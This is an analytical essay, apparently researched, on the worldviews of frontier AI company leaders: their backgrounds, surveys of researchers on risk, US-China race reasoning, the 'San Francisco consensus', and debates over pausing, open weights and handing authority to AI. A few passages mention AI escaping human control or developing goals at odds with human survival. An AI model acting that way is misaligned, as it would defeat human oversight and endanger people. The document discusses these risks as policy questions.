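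OpenAI's internal quarrels have had a similar effect. In November 2023 its board removed Altman, who returned after five days. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, voted to remove him, then signed a letter supporting his return. Sutskever left the next year and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which aims to build a safe, highly capable system before selling anything. When Leike left OpenAI for Anthropic, he said publicly that safety had not kept up with OpenAI's products.

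These disputes are evidence that the leaders are not one group with one opinion. They gave people reasons to look for faults in each other's decisions, and they produced companies with different priorities. But rivals still share what they learned together. Musk and Altman can disagree bitterly about who should control a powerful AI system while both expect that someone will soon build one. Competition may even make companies more alike, because a company that fears falling behind has a reason to copy its rival's latest move.

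### Compared with the old boardroom network

In the old inner circle, a director could learn about a practice at one board meeting and recommend it at another a few weeks later. An executive who changes jobs brings a much deeper knowledge of how the former employer works, but that knowledge starts to go out of date immediately. News therefore spreads better through shared directors than through job changes, which are better suited to spreading methods and ways of thinking about a problem.

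The older network often joined companies in different industries, along with their banks, because the law restricts interlocks between competitors. The AI network connects direct competitors, whose leaders make the same kinds of decisions about the same technology. An assumption that passes from one AI company to another is therefore more likely to affect the same decision at both, such as how to judge a dangerous model, than an idea that passed from a bank to a car maker.

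OpenAI is also central in a different way from a well-connected director. Vernon Jordan's influence in the old network came from the boards he sat on at the time, whereas much of OpenAI's centrality comes from people who have left. Those who now run competing companies may still share some of OpenAI's mistakes, but they don't wait for its opinion before making a decision.

So the estimates of how fast poison pills or backdating spread through shared directors can't be applied directly to AI. A comparable study would record when each company adopted a particular safety test or release rule, then check whether companies that had recently hired senior people from an earlier adopter were quicker to follow. It would need to separate the effect of those hires from that of published research and new regulations, which reach every company at once. It would also need to record which tests later turned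 out to be misleading, because hires can spread good safety tests as well as bad ones.

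## How alike are they in nationality and background, and does it shape their view of risk?

Most heads of the leading AI companies are men with technical training who work in the United States or China. Their nationality poorly predicts how dangerous they think AI is. It may matter more through the belief that slowing down would give a rival country the lead, because that belief gives everyone in one country the same reason to accept a risk.

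### Passport, birthplace and place of work

| Head | Company | Citizenship, where public | Country of birth | Field of study | Works in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic | United States | United States | Physics, biophysics | United States |
| Sam Altman | OpenAI | United States | United States | Computer science (no degree) | United States |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Meta | United States | United States | Computer science, psychology (left before graduating) | United States |
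| Elon Musk | xAI | South Africa, Canada, United States | South Africa | Physics, economics | United States |
| Demis Hassabis | Google DeepMind | Britain | Britain | Computer science, neuroscience | Britain |
| Liang Wenfeng | DeepSeek | China | China | Electronic engineering | China |
| Yang Zhilin | Moonshot AI | – | China | Computer science | China |

Musk is one of several immigrants who run American AI companies. Mira Murati of Thinking Machines Lab comes from Albania, Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence comes from Russia, and Google and Microsoft have appointed chief executives from India. Hassabis is British and works in London, but his company is American-owned.

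Where leaders work probably shapes their view of risk more than their nationality does. Musk and Altman grew up on different continents, but they face the same courts and export rules, and they compete for the same customers, engineers and government contracts. If American law favored haste, both would have a reason to hurry.

Leaders educated in different countries can also share a goal. Yang took his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, while Liang studied in China. Liang once told an interviewer that nobody on the team behind DeepSeek's V2 model had returned from overseas, according to *这份42页的PDF，确实很“梁文锋”* (姚, 2026). Both men's companies say they aim to build artificial general intelligence.

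A leader's field of training could affect how much harm they think delaying AI would do. Amodei began his career as a biologist, and writes that he joined AI in 2014 because he thought it would become the most effective way to speed up medical research. In his September essay, he adds that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Hassabis shared a Nobel Prize in chemistry for using AI to predict the shapes of proteins. If both men expected AI to cure diseases sooner than it will, both would overestimate the harm of slowing down. But Amodei called for a slowdown in the same essay, so a background in medicine evidently doesn't determine a leader's view on slowing down.

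### Do researchers' views differ by region?

The best-known evidence of a regional difference is now ten years old. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed researchers in 2016 who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Of the 1,634 people they contacted, 352 (21%) replied. The survey asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia gave this an even chance of happening within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who had been undergraduates in North America.

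The size of the gap depended heavily on the question. These are the numbers of years, counting from 2016, until each group thought there was an even chance that AI could do the work:

| Work | North America | Asia |
|---|---|---|
| Truck driving | 11 | 10 |
| Retail sales | 20 | 10 |
| Surgery | 41 | 31 |
| AI research | 124 | 109 |
| Every occupation | 169 | 104 |
| Every task | 74 | 30 |

The questions in the last two rows are nearly equivalent, since a machine that can do every task can do every job. But asking about occupations instead of tasks added 74 years to the Asian forecast and 95 years to the North American one. Both changes are larger than the 44-year gap between the regions, so that gap is not firm evidence of a difference in worldview.

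People who disagree about a date can still be wrong in the same direction. If AI became able to do AI research in 2050, the Asian forecast would have been 75 years too late, the North American one 90 years too late, and their average more than 80 years too late.

In their survey, Grace and colleagues used place of undergraduate study as a stand-in for country of origin, and many of the Asian respondents had since moved elsewhere. The researchers also found no sign that gender, seniority or number of citations predicted the forecasts. Most respondents worked in universities, so the results may not apply to executives.

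*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger survey, from 2024, that asked about worries instead of dates. The survey went to 99,516 researchers who had recently published AI papers. About 7.6% started it, and 4,260 responses were complete enough to analyse. Of those who gave a country of work, 25% named the United States, 11% Britain and 8% China. That 8% is only about 300 people, all of whom had published in English and were willing to answer a survey in English.

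O’Donovan and colleagues checked whether researchers in Britain differed markedly from the rest and found no substantial divergence. They didn't report a comparison between the United States and China. Across the whole sample, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and about 3% named existential risk when asked what one thing worried them most. (Someone can think extinction is possible and still worry more about fraud.)

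Other characteristics did predict what people worried about. Among researchers who thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who thought it was not. Among women, 8% named bias, compared with 4% of men. Researchers in companies were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI.

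Knowledge of AI safety may also shape how people view risk. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, those who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. The concern may have come first, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. Still, two leaders from different countries who have both read about it may have more similar views of risk than two from the same country when only one has.

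Interviews suggest a regional difference on a narrower question, whether self-improving AI could set off an "intelligence explosion". In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), participants who knew the Chinese research community reported widespread scepticism there. A professor from China said of Chinese companies, "They just want to use AI to make some money." Several Europeans were sceptical too. These views are compatible with the 2016 result, which seems to point the other way, because someone can expect human-level AI early and still doubt that progress would then become explosive. The paper calls its international comparison speculative because there was so little data.

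### What Chinese leaders say about risk

In September 2026 Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, said that American developers might see risks that Chinese developers cannot. He thought the Chinese companies might "need to speed up their pace" until they could feel those risks too, though he also called for a balance between development and managing risk. Stan (2026) reports in *‘Speed up their pace’* that Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab accepts Xu's premise, saying that people at American companies "may see more dangerous things" because their systems are more advanced.

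On this account, leaders in the two countries disagree because they have seen different evidence, and their views should converge as Chinese models improve. Xu's conclusion is harder to defend, because a company that waits to feel a danger before preparing for it may discover it through an accident, when it could have studied American reports instead. Huawei also sells AI chips, so it would profit if Chinese developers sped up.

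Liang Wenfeng has said little in public, but a transcript of his May 2026 meeting with investors circulated that July. Software produced the transcript from a recording, and DeepSeek has not publicly confirmed it, although investors in the company told a Chinese newspaper that it was genuine. The newspaper's account, *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (李 and 温, 2026), sorts his presentation into ten themes, which include prices, open-source models, computing power and the route to general intelligence, but not danger. Liang expects that once models can learn continually, they will be able to develop their own successors. He also calls "restraint" a core strategy, by which he means giving up short-term profit to improve his chances of building general intelligence.

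The transcript is evidence against the idea that Chinese companies care only about applications. It doesn't show that Liang has no fears, because founders are unlikely to voice them in a pitch to investors.

Other Chinese leaders talk openly about AI that improves itself. Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs (2026) in *Trump on superintelligence*. His impression is that Chinese companies are beginning to take human-level AI seriously but not yet AI far beyond it. If he is right, they may be preparing for misuse and accidents while neglecting the risk of losing control of AI, which worries some of their American counterparts.

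Chinese experts do not all agree about AI risk. Gao Wen, a member of a national advisory committee on AI, told a Hong Kong forum in December 2026 that "Development is paramount", as Faisal (2026) reports in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*. Zhang Hongjiang, a computer scientist who now works in venture capital, takes nearly the opposite view. In Yicai Global's *Far Greater Priority Should be Given to AI Security, Insider Says* (2026), he argues for moving effort from expanding what models can do to testing whether they are safe.

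Official Chinese statements also vary. *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* (Thorbecke, 2026) describes a September essay in which Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, worried mainly that deepfakes and influence campaigns would damage social stability. He did not mention human extinction. Two months later *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Some readers took this as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

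Differences of opinion between the countries may offer less protection against shared mistakes than they seem to. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson (2026), for *How China Thinks About AI*, that Chinese companies see themselves as fast followers. They expect American companies to solve the hard problems of alignment and security, and think they can build on that work. If an American safety method had a hidden flaw, Chinese companies could adopt the flaw along with the method.

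### The belief that a rival rules out restraint

When Thompson talks to people about AI safety, he often hears the argument that America should slow down before someone builds a machine that escapes human control, but can't unless China does, and China won't. He says many people around the industry have defended American strategy to him this way right after admitting that they are not experts on China.

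Senior American politicians use the argument too. In September 2026 Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said that the United States would lose its competitive edge over China if it imposed a moratorium on AI development. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted AI companies held accountable but also stressed staying ahead. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that cites Reuters, includes both remarks. When asked whether the industry should slow down, President Trump said that the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way (Chen, 2026, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*).

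Company leaders share the fear of losing the AI lead to China but don't all draw the same conclusion. *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (The News International, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". He therefore wants to slow down while keeping advanced chips from China, so that China doesn't take the lead in the meantime. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, called access to chips and chip-making tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Johnson disagrees with Amodei about slowing down but also believes that losing the lead to China would be very harmful.

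Agreement between executives and officials is also weaker evidence than it looks, because one group may have persuaded the other. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the idea of an AI race from technology companies to the government. Some of those companies stood to gain from it, including Scale AI, which received a $249 million deal with the Department of Defense in 2022.

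In China the reasoning is different. Gao objected to restrictions because they would hinder development, and Xu argued that Chinese companies were too far behind to see the danger. The experts Qi quotes go further and say that Americans who would slow down and Americans who would not both want to contain China. Experts quoted in a state newspaper may not represent private opinion, but their suspicion has some basis. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, points out that the essay calling for a slowdown also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips.

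### How much would slowing down cost?

Some parts of the belief have better evidence than others. There is good evidence that Chinese companies want to catch up. Liang told his investors that DeepSeek would spare no effort to push the limits of scale, and that only a lack of computing power held it back.

It is less clear how much time a slowdown would give away. In 凤凰网科技's summary of the transcript, *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), Liang puts DeepSeek 12 to 18 months behind the United States, with a twentieth of the computing power. Amodei's estimate of the American lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Liang was asking for money to buy computers, so he had reason to stress the gap. But if his estimate is closer, American companies have more room to slow down than their leaders think. Even on Amodei's figures, Anthropic's six-week delay would use up between a ninth and a quarter of the lead,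 assuming China gained a week for every week of delay.

Most safety measures would reduce America's lead over China far less than a pause would. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that concrete safety demands would shift the race by perhaps 1% or 2%, when America has about ten times China's computing power. A 2% loss would reduce that advantage from 10 times to 9.8 times. The estimate doesn't cover a long pause by America alone, which could reduce the lead much more. It suggests that fear of losing to China is a weak reason to skip a safety test, even if it is a good reason not to stop for years.

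The two countries may not be in the same race. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) says Chinese developers also compete along other lines, partly because of the limits they work under. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Thompson that Chinese leaders see AI mainly as a way to improve many industries, whereas Americans judge every development by whether general intelligence is near. Sheehan accepts that each country has a reason to keep going if the other does, but he doubts that the first to build superintelligence would gain a decisive and permanent advantage. He says nuclear security specialists find that idea hard to accept. Without such an advantage, coming second would be damaging but not final, and a modest delay would be easier to justify.

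The weakest step in the argument is the claim that China will never slow down. Gao's speech supports it, but Trump said in November 2026 that he and President Xi Jinping had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. China's own short record of the meeting gave little more detail, and such an agreement falls far short of a slowdown that either side could verify. Still, a Chinese official's rejection of an American proposal tied to chip restrictions doesn't settle whether China would accept one without them.

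### One mistake on two opposing sides

The belief could lead decision-makers in the same country to misjudge together, because it affects many decisions at once. Suppose a test gives a worrying but unclear result. An executive might decide to release the model anyway because they think delay would help China. The board and the government might then approve the release for the same reason, even if they each read the test result differently.

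Between countries, the same kind of belief produces opposite positions that can hide a shared error. Suppose each government has a 50% chance of accepting a slowdown that the other could verify, and that the two decisions are independent. American leaders think their own government is 80% likely to accept and China's only 20%. Chinese leaders think the reverse:

| | American leaders | Chinese leaders | Average | Truth |
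|---|---|---|---|---|
| The United States would accept | 80% | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| China would accept | 20% | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| Both would accept | 16% | 16% | 16% | 25% |

The two groups err in opposite directions about each government, so their errors cancel when averaged, but they make exactly the same mistake about whether a deal is possible, so averaging doesn't help there. Bringing Chinese and American leaders together could therefore correct their views of each other without correcting their view of a deal, unless they also used the new estimates to recalculate the chance of one. Using the average figures in the first two rows, both groups would get 25%, which is correct.

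## Do they share a worldview, and where do they disagree?

The people who run America's leading AI companies mostly expect AI to keep improving quickly and to do a great deal of good. They agree much less about how dangerous it is and how much power people should give it.

### The San Francisco consensus

Eric Schmidt, who led Google from 2001 to 2011, described the shared part of this outlook in December 2025. Schmidt's *The San Francisco Consensus* is one of 21 essays in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Digitalist Papers Volume 2* (2025). AI experts quarrel about extinction, regulation and whether to publish their models, he writes, but most of the people leading AI development agree on three premises. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) quotes them from the English original. In brief:

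- Scaling laws will hold, so ever-larger models can keep driving rapid progress.
- Progress will come much sooner than people used to expect. Many now think superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, will emerge within two to five years.
- AI that can outdo people at many tasks will bring humanity unprecedented benefits.

The first two premises are closely linked. People who expect superintelligence by 2030 usually do so because they expect scaling to continue, so if scaling failed, their dates would probably be wrong too. All three premises affect judgments of risk, though none is about whether AI will be safe. A leader who expects progress to come later than it does will prepare safeguards too late, and one who overrates the benefits will accept too much danger to get them.

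In an interview transcribed in The Singju Post's *Moonshots 241 w/ Eric Schmidt*, Schmidt says that everyone in San Francisco believes in the consensus, then adds, "everyone I know, anyway". He did not survey anyone, but forecasts that company heads made in 2025 give him some support. Wladawsky-Berger cites Demis Hassabis, who thought a system with all human cognitive abilities was probably three to five years away, and Dario Amodei, who expected "powerful AI" in two to three years.

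Outside Silicon Valley the premises have less support. Schmidt says many Europeans are more sceptical about the pace of AI and its effects on society. *How fast is transformative AI approaching?* (Pethokoukis, 2026) contrasts San Francisco's optimists with mostly East Coast economists, at banks and government institutions, who see only the early days of a build-out. The optimists tend not to treat such doubts as useful information. *Silicon Valley's tone-deaf take on the AI backlash will matter in 2026* (Goldman, 2025) found that they regarded the public's scepticism as deeply misguided.

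Schmidt warns that a widespread belief is not necessarily true. He recalls that many people in Silicon Valley, himself included, were too optimistic in the 2000s about what the internet would do to society.

### How the premises fared in 2026

The consensus is not a shared error if it is correct, and by late 2026 the belief in continued rapid progress had held up well. In October, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told a meeting of the International Monetary Fund that everyone should take AI progress seriously. When he introduced the speech in his newsletter, he wrote that AI was beginning to operate at the frontier of human science, sometimes autonomously (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 477*). In November, Anthropic made a breakthrough on a "Holy Grail" problem in mathematics. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) mentions it among the results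 convincing insiders that superintelligence is imminent.

Predictions in 2025 that progress was about to stall were wrong. But these results don't show how much of the progress came from making models larger, since companies also improve their training methods and give models more time to reason. Leaders could have been right about the pace partly for the wrong reason, which would matter if the other improvements ran out.

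It is too early to judge the second premise, because two to five years from Schmidt's essay falls between December 2027 and December 2030. His own estimates have varied. *Eric Schmidt's San Francisco Consensus about the impact of artificial intelligence* (Sadki, 2025) reports that Schmidt gave the consensus timeline as three years and his own as six, but that in a talk at Harvard he said four.

There are signs that AI is speeding up its own development. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code in September. How much this speeds up research depends partly on how much of the time went to writing code. For example, if coding took up 30% of a project's time and AI eliminated nine-tenths of that, the project would take 73% as long as before, making it about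 1.4 times as fast rather than ten times.

Informed people still disagree about how soon powerful AI will arrive. The AI researchers Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil discussed this in November in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put the chance at about 20%, and his median date for full automation was 2040.

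The third premise is the hardest to assess. New mathematics is a benefit, but gains in health and income take longer to appear. Meanwhile, people in the industry have become more worried. In September 2026, Anthropic insiders warned that AI could kill all humans, days after Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders said the technology was entering a frightening, uncontrollable phase (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*). More than a thousand employees of AI companies also asked the American government to help them pace AI progress, according to Clark. At an October conference of lab executives, researchers and activists in Berkeley, Pariser sensed "fear and dread bordering on panic" beneath the friendly surface (2026, *What I saw around the Curve, 2026*).

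People can fear AI and still believe that it *could* bring unprecedented benefits. Amodei wrote an essay about how much good AI might do, then set out in *The Adolescence of Technology* the dangers that humanity would have to survive first, though he also said he believed deeply that humanity could prevail. Schmidt's wording is consistent with thinking either that AI *will* bring such benefits or that it will do so only if people first solve several hard problems, and someone who holds the first view has less reason to slow down.

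### Fourteen texts by seven authors

*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025) examines AI leaders' writing in much more detail. Pérez-Urbina uses "techno-supremacy doctrine" to mean excessive, often uncritical trust in technology's power to solve society's problems.

The study began with an "elite" of 19 people. They were the chief executives and technology chiefs of the leading companies in generative AI, the heads of four venture capital firms that had invested in OpenAI or Anthropic, the chief executive and technology chief of Nvidia, and Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk. A search in March 2025 found 32 of their essays, opinion articles and book chapters of at least 750 words, dated 2017 or later. Pérez-Urbina kept the seven people who had written the most and the most often, and chose two texts by each. Altman, Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft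 AI run AI businesses, while Marc Andreessen, Vinod Khosla and Hemant Taneja are investors.

Pérez-Urbina then labelled individual sentences. Twelve codes marked expressions of the doctrine, such as predicting a utopian future or calling technology the engine of progress, and each had an opposite code for sentences that contradicted it. Ten more marked ways of responding to concerns about AI, from admitting a risk to dismissing it. Pérez-Urbina converted the counts to rates per 1,000 words, gave the more central or forceful codes double weight, and calculated two scores:

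adherence = points for the doctrine − points against it

balance = the smaller of the two totals / their sum.

In the paper's worked example, a 2,000-word text has six sentences that call technology the driver of progress, which count double, and four that put efficiency first. Per 1,000 words, these score 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8 points. Responses to concerns add 2 points and contrary sentences score 5, so the text's adherence is 10 − 5 = 5 and its balance is 5/15, or 0.33. A balance of 0 means the text is completely one-sided, and 0.5 means it is evenly split.

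The typical text moderately favoured the doctrine, but the scores varied so much that Pérez-Urbina concluded that the elite is not monolithic. Several authors' two texts also differed sharply from each other:

| Author | Earlier text | Later text |
|---|---|---|
| Altman | Moderately for (July 2024) | Extremely for (September 2024) |
| Amodei | Strongly against (2023) | Optimistic, with serious reservations (2024) |
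| Andreessen | Strongly for (June 2023) | Strongly for (October 2023) |
| Khosla | Nearly neutral (2017) | Strongly for (2024) |
| Pichai | Slightly against (2020) | Strongly for (2025) |

Suleyman was the only author who became more critical after the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022. The most extreme scores in both directions appeared from late 2023 onwards, so the leaders' published views grew further apart as the technology advanced.

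Ten of the 14 texts both portrayed a utopian future and treated technology as the main or inevitable driver of progress. Pérez-Urbina argues that together these themes make rapid AI development seem both unavoidable and desirable. But they were the two most common themes, so they would often have appeared together even if they were unrelated. If each had appeared in 12 of the 14 texts, for example, about ten would be expected to contain both by chance.

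Thirteen of the fourteen texts admitted risks, then justified them, played them down or offered a technical fix. Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* admitted no risks.

The scores measure how people write, and a text can score highly without containing an error. A sentence that refutes a concern counts towards the doctrine even if the refutation is correct. Proposing a technical remedy for a risk counts double towards the doctrine, and proposing a law counts double against it. A researcher who suggests a better way to detect deception in AI models therefore looks more like a believer in techno-supremacy. But alignment is at least partly a technical problem, so suggesting a technical remedy is poor evidence of excessive faith in technology.

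Pérez-Urbina is the sole author and reports no second coder, so nobody knows how often another reader would have labelled the sentences differently. Hassabis and Musk had published nothing eligible, because the study left out social media posts and most speeches. The elite it studied included nobody from a Chinese company. Pérez-Urbina acknowledges that two texts per author are too few to separate a change of mind from a change of subject. For example, Amodei's 2023 text was a speech about Anthropic's safety policy, while his 2024 essay was about what AI could do for the world.

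### Does effective altruism supply the assumptions?

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and then do it. Many of its members consider the risk of disaster from advanced AI one of the world's most important problems. Some critics think effective altruism and related movements have given the AI industry a shared set of beliefs.

In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres trace the ambition to build artificial general intelligence to seven overlapping movements. These include effective altruism, transhumanism (which aims to overcome the limits of human biology) and longtermism (which gives great moral weight to the distant future). They argue that the movements have roots in twentieth-century eugenics and have made general intelligence seem like a goal that needs no defence. They also argue that a general intelligence is too undefined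 to test properly for safety, so researchers should build systems for specific tasks instead.

The industry's optimists and pessimists both assume that general intelligence is a sensible thing to build and argue only about how to build it. If Gebru and Torres are right, that shared assumption is a mistake.

Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that effective altruists are too entangled with AI companies, and too willing to let AI take over, to stop the industry. The ties date back to at least 2017, when Open Philanthropy, a funder with close links to the movement, awarded OpenAI $30 million and its head joined OpenAI's board.

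One reply is that the origin of a belief doesn't show whether it is true. Someone who learned to worry about AI from an effective altruist could still be right to worry. Gebru and Torres's argument about testing is stronger here because it doesn't depend on the history of the movements.

Effective altruism also can't explain what the whole industry thinks, because part of the industry is hostile to it. *Effective accelerationism*, a movement that wants to develop technology as fast as possible, chose its name as a jab at effective altruism. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, it counts both effective altruism and AI safety among its chief adversaries. Accelerationists and effective altruists do both expect AI to transform the world, but so do many people who belong to neither movement.

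People who accept the same moral ideas can reach opposite conclusions about AI. Pérez-Urbina notes that longtermism can be a reason to fear AI, because extinction would destroy the whole future, or a reason to build it, because the future might depend on it. Some members of the movement join AI companies and others campaign against them, so membership alone doesn't determine what someone thinks those companies should do.

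Effective altruists may have made AI companies' judgments more varied by bringing in people who worry about catastrophe. They could also have created a shared error if the safety staff at several companies learned to focus on one danger, such as AI escaping human control, and neglect another, such as a few people using AI to seize power. Researchers could check this by comparing how often people inside and outside the movement were wrong on AI questions that have since been answered, and whether those inside tended to err in the same direction.

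### Should people hand decisions to AI?

People can disagree about premises, meaning what they expect to happen, or about policy, meaning what they would choose even if they expected the same things. A public quarrel in November 2026 about giving power to AI was mostly about policy.

Mills reported that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. An old company slide that emerged in a lawsuit described Anthropic's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future, though neither named Anthropic.

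Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" (Castro, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, 2026). He distinguished governing from tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, where giving AI more freedom could save many lives (Ya Libnan, *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI*, 2026). He accused rival chief executives of dealing in slogans, and Suleyman agreed with him (Constantin, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, 2026).

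The two sides may disagree less than they seemed to. Nothing Wang or Altman said rules out self-driving cars, and Amodei had already said that people would want to stay in charge of many decisions even if AI would make them better. The harder cases lie between driving and governing. For example, Amodei has suggested that AI systems might one day direct teams of human scientists, or distribute economic resources according to what the systems think is worth rewarding in people.

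People who favour handing over such decisions often point to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less once statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers. The argument works for cars because crashes are common and easy to count, and a city can withdraw a dangerous model. Nobody has a similar count of how often an economy allocates resources badly, and people might find it hard to take back power from a system that already controlled those resources.

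People can also predict a handover without wanting one. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Mills that the view was "extraordinarily common" in AI safety circles, but that only some of those who held it thought it was good. Musk predicts that people will be like "pet Labradors" beside a superintelligence, and he supports technology to connect brains to computers so that people can keep an advantage. People on every side treat superintelligence as a real prospect, so if it were several decades away, they would all have made the same mistake about timing.

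### Slowing down and publishing models

The argument over the pace of AI development is about both policy and the assumptions behind it. Amodei opposes a general pause and his critic Eli Lifland wants one as soon as possible, but both favour slowing down in some form. In his November reply to Mills's report, Amodei said it might make sense to slow or stop some uses of AI, to limit both job losses and AI's ability to develop more powerful systems by itself.

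Kokotajlo and Erdil show that people can disagree about a premise while largely agreeing about policy. Their estimates of the probability of an intelligence explosion before 2029 differ by at least 30 percentage points. Yet both think that civilisation needs a workable plan for such an upheaval, and that America should stop antagonising China if a global treaty might be necessary.

People disagree about whether anyone *can* stop AI development, which is a question of fact. Schmidt said in the interview that no government or single company could stop or control it. The journalist Garrison Lovely argues in a recent book that stopping is entirely possible but that business interests stand in the way. If most leaders wrongly shared Schmidt's view, they would have little reason to build ways to check that rivals had paused, and a pause would be harder to arrange without them.

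In a Harvard talk described in The Harvard Crimson's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Warns AI Could Think For Itself*, Schmidt said that somebody would eventually have to announce that AI had gone too far, though nobody had agreed where that point was.

Leaders also disagree about *open weights*. A model's weights are the numbers that determine its behaviour, and a developer that publishes them lets anyone run and alter the model. At Harvard, Schmidt said he saw "nothing but open-source leadership in China" and feared that Chinese models would spread faster abroad because they were open. He wanted the American government and charities to pay for open models that reflected American values.

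Opponents of publishing the most capable models reply that a developer cannot recall the weights once they are published, or stop other people from removing the safeguards. Supporters can accept this and still prefer open models because such models leave less power with a few companies. The dispute is therefore partly about values and partly about whether open models help attackers more than defenders, which may change as models improve.

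### Rejecting the premises

Yann LeCun of AMI Labs disputes the first premise. He argues that text leaves out much of what people and animals learn by seeing and acting in the physical world, so larger language models won't be enough. He wants to build *world models*, which learn to predict how the world will change and how actions will affect it.

LeCun has also argued that errors accumulate as a language model writes. If each word had a 0.1% chance of sending an answer irretrievably wrong, a 1,000-word answer would have only a 37% chance of staying right, and a 10,000-word answer would have almost none. The arithmetic is correct, but it applies only if a model can't correct its own mistakes. The mathematical breakthroughs of 2026 depended on long chains of reasoning, so accumulating errors are evidently not the barrier LeCun suggested.

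His point about the physical world has held up better. In November 2026, Erdil still listed robots that could fold laundry at roughly human speed as something to expect in 2027.

Andreessen and Amodei disagree about whether AI is dangerous enough to justify caution. In his manifesto, Andreessen names as an enemy the precautionary principle, the idea that people should avoid serious risks even before they have proof of harm. Amodei's company has a policy that makes developing stronger models depend on safety measures. Whether to be cautious is one of the judgments that matter most, and their disagreement is strong evidence against the idea that everyone with power over AI sees its risks the same way.

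A dissenter can improve a group's average forecast even when the dissenter is wrong. Suppose five leaders expect superintelligence in three years and a sceptic expects it in 20. Adding the sceptic moves the average from three years to 5.8. If the true answer is ten years, the error shrinks from seven years to about four, but if the true answer is four years, the error grows from one year to nearly two. LeCun has no vote at OpenAI or Anthropic, so his doubts affect decisions there only if the people at those companies take his view into account.

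## Do more varied groups judge risk better?

Varied groups sometimes judge better than uniform ones, most clearly when their members have different information or methods and the group uses them. The evidence that ethnic or gender variety improves accuracy is weaker, and very little of the research concerns executives judging a new technology.

### Can a random team beat a team of the best?

The best-known argument for varied groups is mathematical. In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), Lu Hong and Scott Page argued that a team picked at random from a pool of capable people can beat a team of the pool's best individual performers. This result is about searching for a solution, with each member improving on the previous member's attempt, whereas Page's error identity is about averaging estimates.

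A small example from Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, shows how this can happen. A problem has four possible solutions, worth 25, 50, 75 and 100 points. Each solver begins with one of them and either finds a better one or gets stuck:

| Starting solution | Solver 1 reaches | Solver 2 reaches | Solver 3 reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 50 | 25 | 50 |
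| 50 | 50 | 75 | 50 |
| 75 | 100 | 75 | 75 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Average | 75 | 69 | 69 |

Solver 1 has the highest average but gets stuck at 50. Solver 2 can get from 50 to 75, and solver 1 can then get from 75 to 100, so the two together always find the best solution. Ten copies of solver 1 would also get stuck at 50. Romaniega says that a group without solver 1 cannot outperform solver 1, but solvers 2 and 3 together average 81 points.

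Hong and Page's theorem makes four main assumptions:

- No solver ever makes a solution worse, and using the same solver twice in a row achieves nothing extra.
- No solver finds the best solution from every starting point.
- Whenever the current solution is not the best, some solver in the pool can move on from it.
- One solver has a higher average than all the others.

Suppose one team is drawn at random from the pool of solvers, and a second team of the same size is made up of the best performers in a larger random draw. According to the theorem, with probability one, there are sizes for the teams and the larger draw at which the random team does better.

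### Thompson's criticism

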